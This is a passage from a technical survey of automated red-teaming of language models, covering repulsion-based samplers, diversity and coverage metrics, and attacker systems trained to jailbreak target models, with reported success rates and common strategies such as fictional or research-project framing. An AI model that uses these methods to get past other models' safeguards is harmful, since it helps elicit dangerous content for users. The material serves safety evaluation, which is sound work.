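A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between tokens. The probability of failure is defined for each prompt but has no gradient with respect to the tokens, so the attraction term can't be computed. The repulsion term has the same problem, since a particle can't move a small distance away from its neighbour. Many target models are also accessible only through an interface that returns text, not gradients.

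One way round this is to move the vectors that a language model converts tokens into before processing them, since these vectors can take any value. In *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) passed gradients from a safety classifier back through the target model to the prompt, and found more prompts that led to unsafe responses than a reinforcement-learning attacker did. Their method supplies the attraction that SVGD needs, but has no kernel or repulsion. It requires access to the internals of both the target and the classifier, and the optimised prompt may not read like natural text, so one version penalises unrealistic prompts. Repulsion would also be weak here, because a prompt of 20 tokens with 4,096 numbers per token is a point in 81,920 dimensions.

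Another approach adapts SVGD to discrete choices. In *Stein Variational Inference for Discrete Distributions*, Han, Ding and colleagues (2020) convert the discrete distribution into an equivalent piecewise continuous one. For a choice among three words, one could divide a line into three stretches, one per word, and set the density over each stretch to match that word's probability. The particles move along the line, and each represents the word whose stretch it is in. Because the density jumps between stretches, its slope doesn't show which word is better, so Han and colleagues use a version of SVGD that replaces the true gradient with the gradient of a smooth substitute for p. In *Stein variational gradient descent with local approximations*, Yan and Zhou (2021) built such a substitute by training a neural network, for problems in which the gradient is unavailable or takes too much computation.

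Han and colleagues' method outperformed established samplers on discrete graphical models, which are networks of variables with known links. The space of possible texts is much larger. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts, and a substitute would have to predict which of these prompts make the target model fail.

### Particles that are whole policies

*Stein Variational Policy Gradient* (2017) avoids both problems by making each particle a policy's full set of weights, which are continuous. If J(θ) is the expected reward of a policy with weights θ, the target distribution is proportional to exp(J(θ) / α), where α acts as a temperature. The attraction on each policy is then an ordinary reinforcement-learning gradient, shared among similar policies.

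Optimizing an attacker's weights suits text well because the attacker's success rate changes smoothly with those weights, even when the judge returns only yes or no. Training can also estimate the gradient without access to the target model's internals.

The drawback is that the kernel now compares the policies' weights, and two policies with different weights can behave identically. For example, swapping two hidden neurons in a network, along with their connections, changes the weights but none of the outputs. Repulsion could therefore push the attackers' weights apart without making their attacks different.

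Zheng, Vasile and colleagues (2026) address this for drones and robot arms in *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals*. They train 64 policies together and compare the actions the policies take in the same situations. On a task with two valid routes, all six training runs kept both, with an average of 34 policies on one and 30 on the other, and the policy they selected succeeded 99.65% of the time. Counting the policies on each route comes close to measuring coverage directly, but the task has only two modes, and the comparison runs used one policy instead of 64. A run with 64 policies and no repulsion might also have found both routes from different random starts.

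### Stein variational search over discrete solutions

*Stein Variational Black-Box Combinatorial Optimization* (Landais, Goudet and colleagues, April 2026) applies the idea to discrete problems. Its method, SVGD-EDA, builds on estimation-of-distribution algorithms, which draw solutions from a probability model, score them, and shift the model towards the better ones. These algorithms tend to converge early on one region, much as attackers do.

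SVGD-EDA keeps seven models, each of which is a particle. For a problem with 256 yes-or-no variables, a particle is a list of 256 numbers that set the probability of a yes for each variable separately. In each round, every model draws 13 solutions. The algorithm ranks all 91 together, scores them from 1 (best) to −1 (worst), and uses these scores in the SVGD update. Because of the ranking, the scale of the original scores doesn't affect the search, which would also be useful with a judge's scores.

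The tests used artificial problems in which each variable's contribution to the score depends on up to eight other variables. More of these dependencies create more local optima. Each method had 50,000 evaluations per run and 100 runs per problem configuration. SVGD-EDA ranked first in 17 of 24 configurations against more than 80 other algorithms, and its average rank was 5.4, compared with 10.6 for the next best. It did badly on the problems with the most dependencies and three options per variable, ranking 14th, 44th and 46th as the number of variables rose from 64 to 256.

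Landais and colleagues also ran the seven models without interaction. The interacting version scored up to 15% higher on large problems with many local optima, and more than 10% higher on all the problems with three options per variable. They attribute this to repulsion, but the comparison removed the shared gradients along with the repulsion, so either could have produced the gain. The score was the value of the best solution found. Repulsion can help a search escape a poor local optimum and still leave it with only one good solution, so these results provide little evidence about how many modes the models covered.

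Landais and colleagues also found that, with a fixed number of evaluations, performance fell when they used more than 14 models, because each had too few evaluations to improve. On larger or more complex problems, the best number was about five to seven. They also question their own kernel, which measures distance between the underlying parameters. These are log-odds, so values of 5 and 10 mean probabilities of 99.3% and 99.995%, which behave almost the same, while 0 and 1 mean 50% and 73%. Yet the distance between the first pair is five times the distance between the second.

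### Experts as particles inside a language model

Training a population of language models would take a lot of compute. *Variational Proximal Policy Optimization* (Dia, June 2026) instead treats parts of one model as the particles. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains 20 blocks (experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them. It has 33 billion parameters, of which about 4 billion are active at a time.

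Dia's method, VP₂O, changes how reinforcement learning updates the experts. For each expert, it finds the direction in which that expert's output matrix stretches inputs most. The kernel between two experts is the cosine between their directions, up to a scaling factor. Experts that often work on the same tokens share gradients, while a repulsion term acts between experts that rarely do. VP₂O also adds a loss from earlier work that makes the outputs of different experts less alike.

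The comparison model had the same architecture, data and compute but was trained with GRPO. Scores are averages over checkpoints, at maximum output lengths of about 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

| Benchmark | GRPO, 8K | VP₂O, 8K | GRPO, 16K | VP₂O, 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 68.2% | 70.8% | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64.2% | 63.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1419 | 1416 | 1487 | 1666 |
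| IFBench, strict, by prompt (instructions) | 58.1% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 66.2% |

Training took 5–8% longer. Dia also reports a 32% cut in the length of final answers on AIME problems at the shorter limit. At the longer limit the final answers were 59 tokens shorter, but the model wrote about 2,300 more tokens of reasoning before them.

These gains are useful and add little overhead, but they are weak evidence for repulsion because the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the Stein update from the effects of the extra loss and the other changes to GRPO. Dia acknowledges not reporting how much the experts overlap or how the router uses them. The benchmarks also measure only correct answers and don't count distinct solutions.

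VP₂O's formula, as printed, would also make the experts more alike. SVGD's repulsion uses the derivative of the kernel with respect to the other particle's position, but VP₂O's formula uses the derivative with respect to the expert's own weights and adds it with a positive sign. In the two-particle example, the same change would push the particle at 0.5 towards the one at 0.7. The code may use the correct sign.

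### No published SVGD attacker

As of December 2026, no published work appears to use SVGD to generate attacks on a language model, whether for red teaming or jailbreaking. The closest is *VERA* (2025), which, like SVGD, aims to approximate a probability distribution, in this case one that favours prompts that are plausible and likely to draw a harmful response. But *VERA* trains a single attacker with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, and has no particles that repel one another. Its objective is equivalent to maximising the log-probability of the harmful response with a KL penalty of weight 1. The GFlowNet attacker of Lee and colleagues has a similar goal.

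Training several attackers as particles looks like the most practical design, since it needs only the judge's scores. To save memory, the attackers could share one language model and differ only in a small set of added weights. The kernel is harder to design. Zheng and colleagues could compare their robots' actions because an action such as a thrust command is a continuous number, so the kernel has a derivative with respect to the policy's weights. The embedding of a sampled attack has no such derivative, because the attacker chose its tokens from a discrete vocabulary. A developer could estimate the derivative from many samples, though the estimate would be noisy, or compare the attackers' next-token probabilities on a shared set of texts. Those probabilities are smooth in the weights, but they reflect differences in wording more directly than differences in the weakness an attack exploits.

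## How coverage is measured and what the measures miss

Researchers compare attackers using the same kinds of similarity function that samplers use to make attacks differ from one another. If the function measures similarity in wording or topic instead of in the weakness an attack exploits, it distorts both the search and the comparison. Every common measure of coverage can rise even when an attacker has found no new failure mode.

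### Wording and embedding distance

Self-BLEU measures variety in wording. BLEU, a score from machine translation, rates how many runs of one, two, three or more words two texts share. Self-BLEU averages it between each attack and the others in the set, so a lower value means more varied wording. Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, turn it into a diversity score for an attack p:

D_token(p) = 1 − average of BLEU(p, p′) over the other attacks p′

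An attacker that keeps paraphrasing one attack raises this score, because a paraphrase shares few runs of words with the original.

Mean pairwise embedding distance is less sensitive to paraphrase. For n attacks with embeddings e₁ to eₙ, it is

D = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)), summed over all pairs i < j

Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) halves each distance, so the 0.211 that Tava recorded before training would be 0.106 on its scale.

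An attacker can raise this distance by using one attack strategy on many topics. To measure how much the topic matters, Song and colleagues had a language model combine each of 50 harmful requests, which they call intents, with several known attack strategies. With one embedding model and one set of strategies, prompts that shared both intent and strategy had an average cosine similarity of 0.717, compared with 0.649 for prompts that shared only the intent and 0.347 for prompts that shared only the strategy. Across two embedding models and two sets of strategies, changing the intent lowered the similarity 2.3 to 5.4 times as much as changing the strategy.

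This matters most when researchers pool attacks on many intents. With ten attacks on each of ten intents, 4,500 of the 4,950 pairs compare attacks on different intents. ADV-LLM, one of the attackers in the comparison, had a pooled distance of 0.305 on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests. When Song and colleagues removed the intent from the embeddings, the distance fell to 0.004. Nearly all of the apparent diversity had come from the requests the researchers supplied.

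The CoFiBreak study used LEACE to remove intent from the attack embeddings. After this transformation, no linear classifier can tell from an embedding which request the attack pursued, though nonlinear traces may remain. The choice of measure also changed the ranking. CoFiBreak, the study's own attacker, tied for fifth out of ten by the ordinary pooled distance and came first by the intent-erased distance.

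### Clusters, categories and topics

Another approach is to group the embeddings into clusters and count the clusters. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses DBSCAN, an algorithm that links attacks within a distance ε of one another. Lowering ε can raise the count without any change in the attacks, because a large ε puts nearly everything in one cluster while a small ε leaves most attacks in clusters of their own. When Hu and colleagues varied ε, the counts changed, but an attacker trained for variety always produced more clusters than one trained without that aim. The same kind of choice affects the numbers of unique attacks in the Stable-GFlowNet study discussed later.

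Taxonomies replace clusters with categories that people define, and the measure is the number of categories in which at least one attack succeeded. If the categories are kinds of harm, one trick that works on all of them produces a full count. Counting attack strategies instead comes closer to measuring coverage, but splitting a category in two can raise the count without a new attack.

Ding and colleagues wanted a measure that would respond to topic and ignore wording. They take embeddings from LLaMA-Guard-3-1B, a small model trained to classify unsafe conversations, and embed each attack together with the response it drew. An attack's topic diversity is

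D_topic = 1 − average cosine similarity to its k nearest neighbours

They checked the measure on collections of prompts whose templates and topics they knew. The ranges in the table come from three collections each.

| Collection | Token diversity | Sentence-embedding diversity | Topic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics | 0.01–0.04 | 0.21–0.27 | 0.11–0.15 |
| Many templates, one topic | 0.03–0.09 | 0.26–0.50 | 0.03–0.05 |
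| Many templates, many topics | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The topic measure works as Ding and colleagues intended, but an attacker could score high on it with a single strategy, because applying one template to many topics scores almost as high as applying many templates to them.

The sentence embeddings in this table vary more with the template than with the topic, which seems to contradict Song and colleagues. The results probably differ because a fixed template can make up most of a prompt's text, and a topic such as malware includes many different requests. In Song and colleagues' test, a language model worked each strategy into one specific request.

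Ding and colleagues filter out the template when measuring diversity, while Song and colleagues filter out the topic. Topic diversity is the better guide to what an attacker has missed if the target's safety training left out a whole subject, but the intent-erased distance is better if one trick gets past the safeguards on every subject. A developer usually doesn't know in advance which of these weaknesses the target has.

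Attackers that score well on the older measures can still be narrow in topic. Ding and colleagues found that an attacker trained only for success against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote mostly about hackers. CALM, an attacker rewarded for varied wording and embeddings, wrote mostly about assassins. Their own attacker, RedTopic, adds topic diversity to the reward. They report that it finds 50% more distinct topic-level vulnerabilities per 100 attempts than earlier methods. This comparison uses the sum of the successful attacks' diversity scores divided by the number of attempts, not a count of vulnerabilities. That equals the success rate multiplied by the average diversity of the successful attacks, so a higher success rate raises the result even if average diversity stays the same. An attacker with a success rate of 80% and an average diversity of 0.1 gets the same result as one with 20% and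 0.4.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, measure diversity as an effective number of items. Let K be the matrix of similarities among n attacks, with ones on its diagonal, and let λ₁ to λₙ be the eigenvalues of K/n, which add up to 1. The score is

VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score of a set of n attacks is n if the attacks are all unrelated and 1 if they are all copies. In the section on DPPs, two sets of four attacks had almost the same average distance, although one consisted of two pairs of near-copies. The Vendi score distinguishes them, at 2.05 for the clustered set and 3.26 for the spread-out one. The determinant also distinguishes them, but a single exact copy makes it zero whatever else is in the set, so it is a poor way to compare large sets.

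The Vendi score can rise when an attacker divides its attacks more evenly, even if it finds fewer failure modes. Suppose one attacker's 1,000 successful attacks fall into three unrelated failure modes, with 900 in the first, 90 in the second and 10 in the third, and all attacks within a mode count as identical. Its score is 1.43. A second attacker that splits its attacks equally between the first two modes scores 2.00, although it misses the third.

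*Cousins of the Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting, the order q, that controls how much rare items count, and recommends a value between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. At q = 0.1, the three-mode set scores 2.65 and the two-mode set still scores 2.00, which puts them in the right order. But no value of q can correct a poor similarity function. If similarity depends only on topic, for example, one trick applied to ten topics scores 10.

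### CoFiBreak's reward for new strategies

Song and colleagues built CoFiBreak's training reward around their finding about intent. The attacker is a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters that writes all the turns of a conversation in advance. It trains with GRPO in groups of 28 attacks on the same intent. Besides the usual reward for success, it can earn a coarse reward for using neglected strategies and a fine reward for avoiding repeated content.

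Only attacks that a judge scores above 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 can earn these extra rewards. In a test on 30 intents, removing this threshold raised the average embedding distance from 0.259 to 0.321 but lowered the success rate for single attempts from 66.7% to 41.3%. Varied attacks that fail can therefore also inflate a diversity score.

For the coarse reward, a judge labels each turn with any of seven strategies it uses. Let pᵢ(k) be the share of attack i's labels that name strategy k, and p̄(k) the average share among the group's eligible attacks. With H(pᵢ) for the entropy of the attack's own labels, the reward is

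Rᵢ = −Σ pᵢ(k) log p̄(k) − 0.3 H(pᵢ)

If one strategy makes up 80% of the labels in a group and another makes up 20%, an attack that uses only the common one earns 0.22 and an attack that uses only the rare one earns 1.61.

The fine reward is a form of repulsion. Using intent-erased embeddings, it rewards each attack with 1 minus its cosine similarity to the closest other attack in the group. A second term does the same with the 16 nearest attacks from earlier training steps, so that the attacker doesn't reuse one template for every intent. In the test on 30 intents, removing the fine reward lowered the average distance from 0.259 to 0.177, and removing the coarse reward lowered it to 0.235.

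SEMA is the most informative comparison because it starts from the same model and uses the same reward for success but has no diversity term. Each attacker had ten attempts per intent on AdvBench, and the table shows the share of intents with at least one success.

| | SEMA | CoFiBreak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the training target) | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.4% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 26.9% | 20.0% |
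| Intent-erased distance | 0.174 | 0.363 |

The larger distance is weak evidence of better coverage, since CoFiBreak was trained on a similar quantity. The count of strategies is stronger evidence. Song and colleagues had a model label the successful attacks from a separate list of 397 fine-grained strategies and quote the words that supported each label. An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new strategy, so they compared attackers at equal numbers of successes, averaging over 80 random orderings. On HarmBench, another list of harmful requests, CoFiBreak used 1.9 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times against Claude Opus 4.6, and 2.0 times against Gemini 3.1 Pro. SEMA was the strongest of the five other attackers whose attacks they labelled.

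These numbers are better than most in this literature, but they don't count failure modes directly. CoFiBreak's conversations have more labels each (3.07 compared with 2.67 for SEMA), which accounts for a small part of the gain. A label shows that a successful attack used a strategy, but the attack might have worked without it. The paper prints four complete attacks, each against a different target, and all four open with a writing or research project and develop in a similar way. Attacks that exploit the same weakness can get different labels from a list of 397 strategies.

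Fictional framing was the most common strategy in successful attacks on GPT-5-mini, while requests for step-by-step instructions were the most common for the other two targets. The ten most common strategies made up only about half of all uses against each target, so a developer who tested only those would miss many less common ones.

### Entropy bonuses that changed only the phrasing

Holding the intent fixed doesn't make the older measures reliable. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three attackers from the same 14-billion-parameter model, using GRPO against GPT-4.1 for 200 steps. The first had no protection against collapse. The second received a bonus when the entropy of its next-token probabilities fell too low. The third used OPEFO, which rescales the training updates to keep that entropy steady. Each attacker then wrote eight attacks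 for every request in a test set.

| | No protection | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus increased measured variety somewhat but lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, however, they found the same narrow set of strategies. The attackers without a bonus nearly always presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel. The attacker with the bonus also used documentaries, training courses and consultancies, but these were still harmless fictional or professional settings for the same request. The bonus was also hard to tune. At a maximum weight of 0.1 it kept entropy at a moderate level,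 but at 0.15 the attacker's text became incoherent.

They attribute this to GRPO, which rewards whatever framing works and gives the attacker no reason to try another. Token entropy can rise through new phrasing alone, so they suggest a reward that compares strategies, and CoFiBreak later used one. They read the attacks informally and didn't count strategies, but their reading shows that Self-BLEU can improve by more than a quarter while a reader sees little change in strategy.

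### Coverage, diversity and fidelity at fixed compute

Hu and colleagues separate three goals that a single score would combine. Their attacker, Jailbreak-Zero, receives a written safety policy, such as a definition of hate speech, and must produce attacks that make the target violate it. They use 14 policies and define the goals as follows.

- Coverage is the share of policies for which more than 10% of the attacker's attempts are unique successes. An attack is unique if its overlap in two-word runs with every earlier success is below one third.
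- Diversity is the number of DBSCAN clusters among 1,000 successful attacks on a policy, averaged over the policies.
- Fidelity is how closely the attacks resemble real users' prompts. A small language model trained on real prompts computes the perplexity of both, which is lower for text the model finds more predictable, and fidelity is the perplexity of the real prompts divided by that of the attacks.

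This coverage measure is much coarser than the share of failure modes reached. A single trick, worded in enough different ways, could cover all 14 policies. Hu and colleagues also note that high coverage can mean either a better attacker or a less safe target.

The target in these tests was Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, and an attack counted as a success only if all five sampled responses were unsafe. Hu and colleagues trained the attacker on pairs of successful and unsuccessful attacks. They started with a larger set of successful attacks and repeatedly removed one of the two most similar attacks to favour diversity. To favour fidelity, they added pairs in which both attacks succeeded but one looked more like a real user's prompt.

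| Attacker | Policies covered | Average success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 of 14 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 13 of 14 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and diversity | 12 of 14 | 52.5% | 346 | 0.436 |
| Trained for success and fidelity | 12 of 14 | 50.9% | 169 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all three | 12 of 14 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

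The goals compete because the number of attempts is fixed. An attempt on an unfamiliar topic is less likely to succeed than another variation on a proven attack, so an attacker that explores gets fewer successes. Restricting attacks to phrases that real users would write also rules out some of the most effective attacks. The conflict is clearest when the attacker is trained for success alone, where the success rate more than doubled while the number of clusters fell.

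The attacker trained for all three goals beat the untrained one on every measure, but the budget counts only the attacks written during the test, not the computation spent on training. Among the trained attackers, each gain on one measure came with a loss on another. The loss from removing near-duplicates was relatively small. It lowered the success rate by less than four points and nearly doubled the number of clusters.

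### Estimating what the attacks have not reached

All of these measures describe the attacks that an attacker has found. Good-Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the same attacks to estimate how much is still missing. Suppose 200 successful attacks use various strategies, and 12 of the attacks use a strategy that appears only once. If we set aside one of those 12, its strategy is absent from the other 199, so it would have been a new discovery. This is true of 12 attacks out of 200. The estimated probability that the next successful attack uses an unseen strategy is therefore

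f₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6%

where f₁ is the number of strategies seen exactly once and n the number of successful attacks. This probability is called the missing mass.

With 200 attacks, the estimate is rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the error that holds with probability 1 − γ:

|error| ≤ 1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

At 95% confidence, this bound is 36 percentage points for 200 attacks, so the missing mass is only guaranteed to be below about 42%. Reducing the bound to 5 points takes about 10,000 attacks. The true error is usually smaller, because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution.

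The missing 6% could consist of one strategy or a thousand. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies these ideas to deployed machine-learning systems, also cites a method by the statistician Anne Chao for estimating a lower limit on the number of unseen categories. The limit is f₁² / (2f₂), where f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If six strategies appeared twice in the example, the lower limit would be about 12 unseen strategies.

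The Good-Turing estimate also depends on what counts as one strategy. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied Good-Turing to written criteria for judging text. When it grouped the criteria finely by shared words, nearly every criterion formed its own group, and the estimated chance that the next one would be new stayed near 100%. A judge's errors can also raise the estimate, because a harmless response wrongly counted as a failure may look like a strategy that appeared once.

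The most serious limit for red teaming is that the 6% applies only to further attacks from the same attacker. In the ten-mode example with a KL penalty weight of 0.001, the attacker puts 99.9985% of its probability on one mode. Two hundred of its successes would almost certainly all fall in that mode, so this collapsed attacker would get a Good-Turing estimate of 0%, the best possible score. The estimate is accurate for the attacker's next attack, which will very probably be of the same kind, but the other nine modes remain unseen and someone else could find them.

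*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the missing mass for the tasks a system will handle in use. Checking such an estimate repeatedly and stopping the first time it looks low enough is a common mistake, so the paper's method gives an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks. On records of coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 categories, the method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. With an imperfect automatic judge, it needed only 896 checked labels but 8,943 sessions.

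The method can also correct for test tasks that differ from real ones, by weighting each failure by the ratio of its task's probability in real use to its probability in testing. The developer has to know these ratios, and they must have an upper limit. Attacks written by a language model would rarely meet either condition, since nobody knows how likely a hostile user is to write a given text, and the ratio has no upper limit for texts that the attacking model almost never writes.

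Li and colleagues offer a definition of novelty that would suit red teaming well. A failure is new if the fixes already made for earlier failures would not prevent it. This definition groups failures by cause, which no embedding does reliably, but the developer has to make and test the fixes.

Good-Turing also assumes that attacks are sampled independently, which samplers with repulsion violate by design. A k-DPP with an ideal kernel could return one attack from each of ten modes. Every mode would then appear exactly once, and Good-Turing would estimate that 100% of the probability is unseen, even if no other modes existed. A developer who uses a DPP should therefore apply the estimate to the pool of candidates before the DPP selects from it.

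## Experiments that add repulsion to attackers of language models

Researchers can test whether repulsion helps an attacker by running the attacker with and without it. A few have done this with a DPP, either in the step where a search selects which prompts to keep or in the reward for reinforcement learning. They usually measured attack success rate, although the main reason to add repulsion is to find more kinds of failure.

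### Picking the survivors of each search round

Zhang and Wan (2024), in *DPP-Based Adversarial Prompt Searching for Lanugage Models*, searched for prompts that make a model produce a given toxic phrase. They called the method ASRA, and what appears to be a later version is called DPP-based Stochastic Trigger Searching (DSTS). The models they attacked came out between 2019 and 2024, so the success rates describe older models.

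ASRA searches with five prompts at a time. Each round produces 32 variants of each prompt, then cuts these 160 candidates back to five. The usual rule keeps the five with the best scores, but these are often variants of one prompt, so after several rounds all five prompts can be near-copies.

ASRA uses a DPP for this step. A candidate's score s is the log-probability that the target produces the phrase, rescaled so that the scores in the pool have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its quality is

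q = exp(αs + β), with α = θ / (2(1 − θ))

Here θ is the weight on quality relative to variety, and β is a constant that doesn't affect which five candidates are selected. To compare two prompts, ASRA concatenates each prompt's token vectors, takes the cosine between the two results and converts it to (1 + cosine) / 2. A greedy algorithm then adds one candidate at a time.

The chosen values of θ make repulsion weak. Suppose prompts have five tokens, all token vectors have the same length, and different tokens have unrelated vectors. Two prompts that match in four positions then have a similarity of 0.9, and two that match in none have a similarity of 0.5. ASRA set θ to 0.8, which makes α equal to 2. When the algorithm picks its second survivor, it prefers a near-copy of the first to an unrelated prompt if the near-copy's score is more than about 0.34 standard deviations higher. DSTS used a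 θ of 0.9, and with the same formula the margin drops to about 0.15, so the DPP mostly affects choices between prompts with nearly equal scores.

Zhang and Wan tested ASRA on six models with lists of one-, two- and three-word phrases. The DPP raised the success rate in 14 of the 18 combinations, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in two. The average gain was 1.3 percentage points. The largest gain was with two-word phrases on LLaMA-7B, where the success rate rose from 30.1% to 36.0%. ARCA, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, reached 6.4% on the same task, so about 24 points of ASRA's 30-point lead over ARCA came from other parts of the search.

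The DSTS experiment used AdvBench, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

| Target | Without DPP | With DPP | Extra requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 39.04% | 42.31% | 17 |
| Vicuna-7B | 43.08% | 44.81% | 9 |

With 520 requests and a success rate near 41%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about three percentage points, so neither gain is convincing on its own. Comparing the runs request by request could be more precise. The reported figures also aren't fully consistent. The main DSTS results differ slightly from those in the ablation (the comparison with one part removed). For three-word phrases on LLaMA-7B, ASRA's success rate with the DPP is 10.71% in one place and 12.41% in another, against 9.98% without it. Still, most of the ASRA comparisons show a higher success rate with the DPP, so it probably helps a little.

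The DPP probably helps because it keeps the search from concentrating on one dead end. In a run that Zhang and Wan illustrate, the five survivors became almost identical under the usual rule, while the DPP kept every pairwise similarity below 0.7. They also tried TextRank, which ranks texts by their similarity to other texts and ignores quality, and success on the two-word list fell to 1.3%. This confirms that selection has to take quality into account, but it is weak evidence about variety because TextRank normally favours the most typical texts. On LLaMA-7B, each round took 0.834 seconds, of which the DPP took 0.002.

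These results don't measure coverage, because ASRA stops as soon as one prompt works and so finds at most one attack per phrase. Ten different prompts that all worked would count the same as one. The kernel also compares tokens position by position, so it scores two prompts with no tokens in common as dissimilar even though they may succeed for the same reason.

### Picking the next batch of tests

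A year earlier, *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had used a DPP to save queries. The method starts from a pool of up to a million ready-made user messages and sends only some of them to the target. After each batch, it fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the judge's score for each untested message and the variance of that prediction. It then ranks the pool by how much each message is expected to improve on the results so far, and the DPP picks the next ten tests from the top 200.

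The first of the ten is the top-ranked message. A greedy DPP picks the other nine without regard to rank, using the covariance matrix of the predictions as its kernel. In this kernel, a message's variance takes the place of its squared quality. A message close to one already tested has a small variance, because its score is easy to predict. The DPP therefore favors messages that differ from past tests as well as from each other.

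This kernel also has the unusual advantage of adapting to the target, which ASRA's fixed kernel can't do. The Gaussian process has a separate length scale for each entry of the embedding and refits these scales to the judge's scores. If an entry is irrelevant to whether the target fails, its scale can grow until differences in that entry barely affect the kernel. But the Gaussian process gets only one score per message, so it can't distinguish two causes of failure that produce equally offensive replies.

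The main target was BlenderBot, a chatbot with three billion parameters, and each method was allowed 20,000 queries. On a pool of a million machine-written messages, random testing drew an offensive reply 0.8% of the time and the Bayesian method 10.3%. A version of the Bayesian method that also replaces up to three words in a message reached 39.1%. The best attacker that writes new messages reached 12.0%, even though it had used the target's replies to the entire pool for training.

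These results can't show what the DPP contributed, because they come from the whole method, and learning from past tests could account for most of the gain. The diversity figures can't show it either, because the search has a second form of repulsion, a penalty on Self-BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is lower when messages are more varied. The penalty grows when the successful messages score above a chosen level and shrinks when they score more than a point below it. Lee and colleagues set that level 0.1 points below the score of random testing. The basic version finished at 50.8, against 51.6 for random testing, so its score was where the adjustable penalty should have put it.

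### Paying an attacker to differ from its group

Repulsion can also be added through the reward. *MJ* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker that holds conversations of up to five turns with the target. The attacker produces ten conversations for each harmful request, a judge scores the target's reply at every turn, and a variant of GRPO compares the ten. Training has no KL penalty and only a small entropy term, so little stops the attacker from collapsing. An optional DPP bonus, adapted from Chen and colleagues' work on varied answers, is meant to prevent this.

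At each turn, let L be the matrix of dot products between the embeddings of the ten attacks, and let L₋ᵢ be the same matrix without attack i. The bonus for attack i is

dᵢ = log [ det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ]

Removing attack i from the group would lower the log-determinant by dᵢ. The attacker receives λdᵢ, where λ is a weight, on top of the judge's reward, but only if that reward reaches a threshold. Varied attacks that achieve nothing therefore earn no bonus, and neither do new kinds of attack that almost work.

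If embeddings have length 1 and all ten attacks are identical, det(L + I) is 11. Removing one attack lowers it to 10, so each attack earns log(11/10), or about 0.095. An attack at right angles to all the others earns log 2, or about 0.693. More generally, if the group consists of clusters of exact copies and the clusters are at right angles to one another, an attack in a cluster of m copies earns log(1 + 1/m).

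| Copies in the cluster | Bonus for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 0.182 |
| 10 | 0.095 |

GRPO changes the effect of these numbers because it subtracts the group's average and divides by the standard deviation. If all ten attacks in a turn earn the same passing reward from the judge and nine are copies of one another, every advantage at that turn is zero without the bonus. With the bonus, the distinct attack gets an advantage of 3 and each copy gets −0.33. The size of λ doesn't matter here because the division cancels it. But if all ten attacks are copies, each earns the same bonus of 0.095, the subtraction removes it, and the attacker has no incentive to try something else. SVGD has the same weakness when two particles are at the same point.

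The bonus also depends on how well the embedding separates different strategies. All ten attacks pursue the same request, so differences between requests don't affect the comparison. With the average similarities that Song and colleagues measured between prompts for the same request, the bonus per attack would be 0.34 if all ten attacks shared a strategy and only slightly higher, 0.39, if they all used different ones. Park and colleagues used a different embedding model, so their gap could be wider.

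Three attackers were trained with and without the bonus against Llama 3.1 8B, then tested on three other models of similar size from 2024. The table shows the share of requests for which at least one of three conversations succeeded, averaged over three lists of requests. The warm start is a short round of supervised training on the attacker's own usable outputs.

| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B, no bonus | Llama 3.1 8B, bonus | Other targets, no bonus | Other targets, bonus |
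|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 93.9% | 93.0% | 92.6% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3 | 97.3% | 96.0% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3 with warm start | 98.6% | 97.2% | 98.0% | 96.8% |

All six averages fell, by between 0.9 and 1.9 points. But the bonus helped the Qwen2.5 attacker against Gemma 2 9B, its hardest target, raising its success from 75.5% to 80.0% on HarmBench and from 74.0% to 81.3% on another list, StrongREJECT. This fits the idea that variety helps most when the favourite attack often fails. However, against the same target, the success of the Qwen3 attacker without the warm start fell from 93.8% to 88.5% on StrongREJECT.

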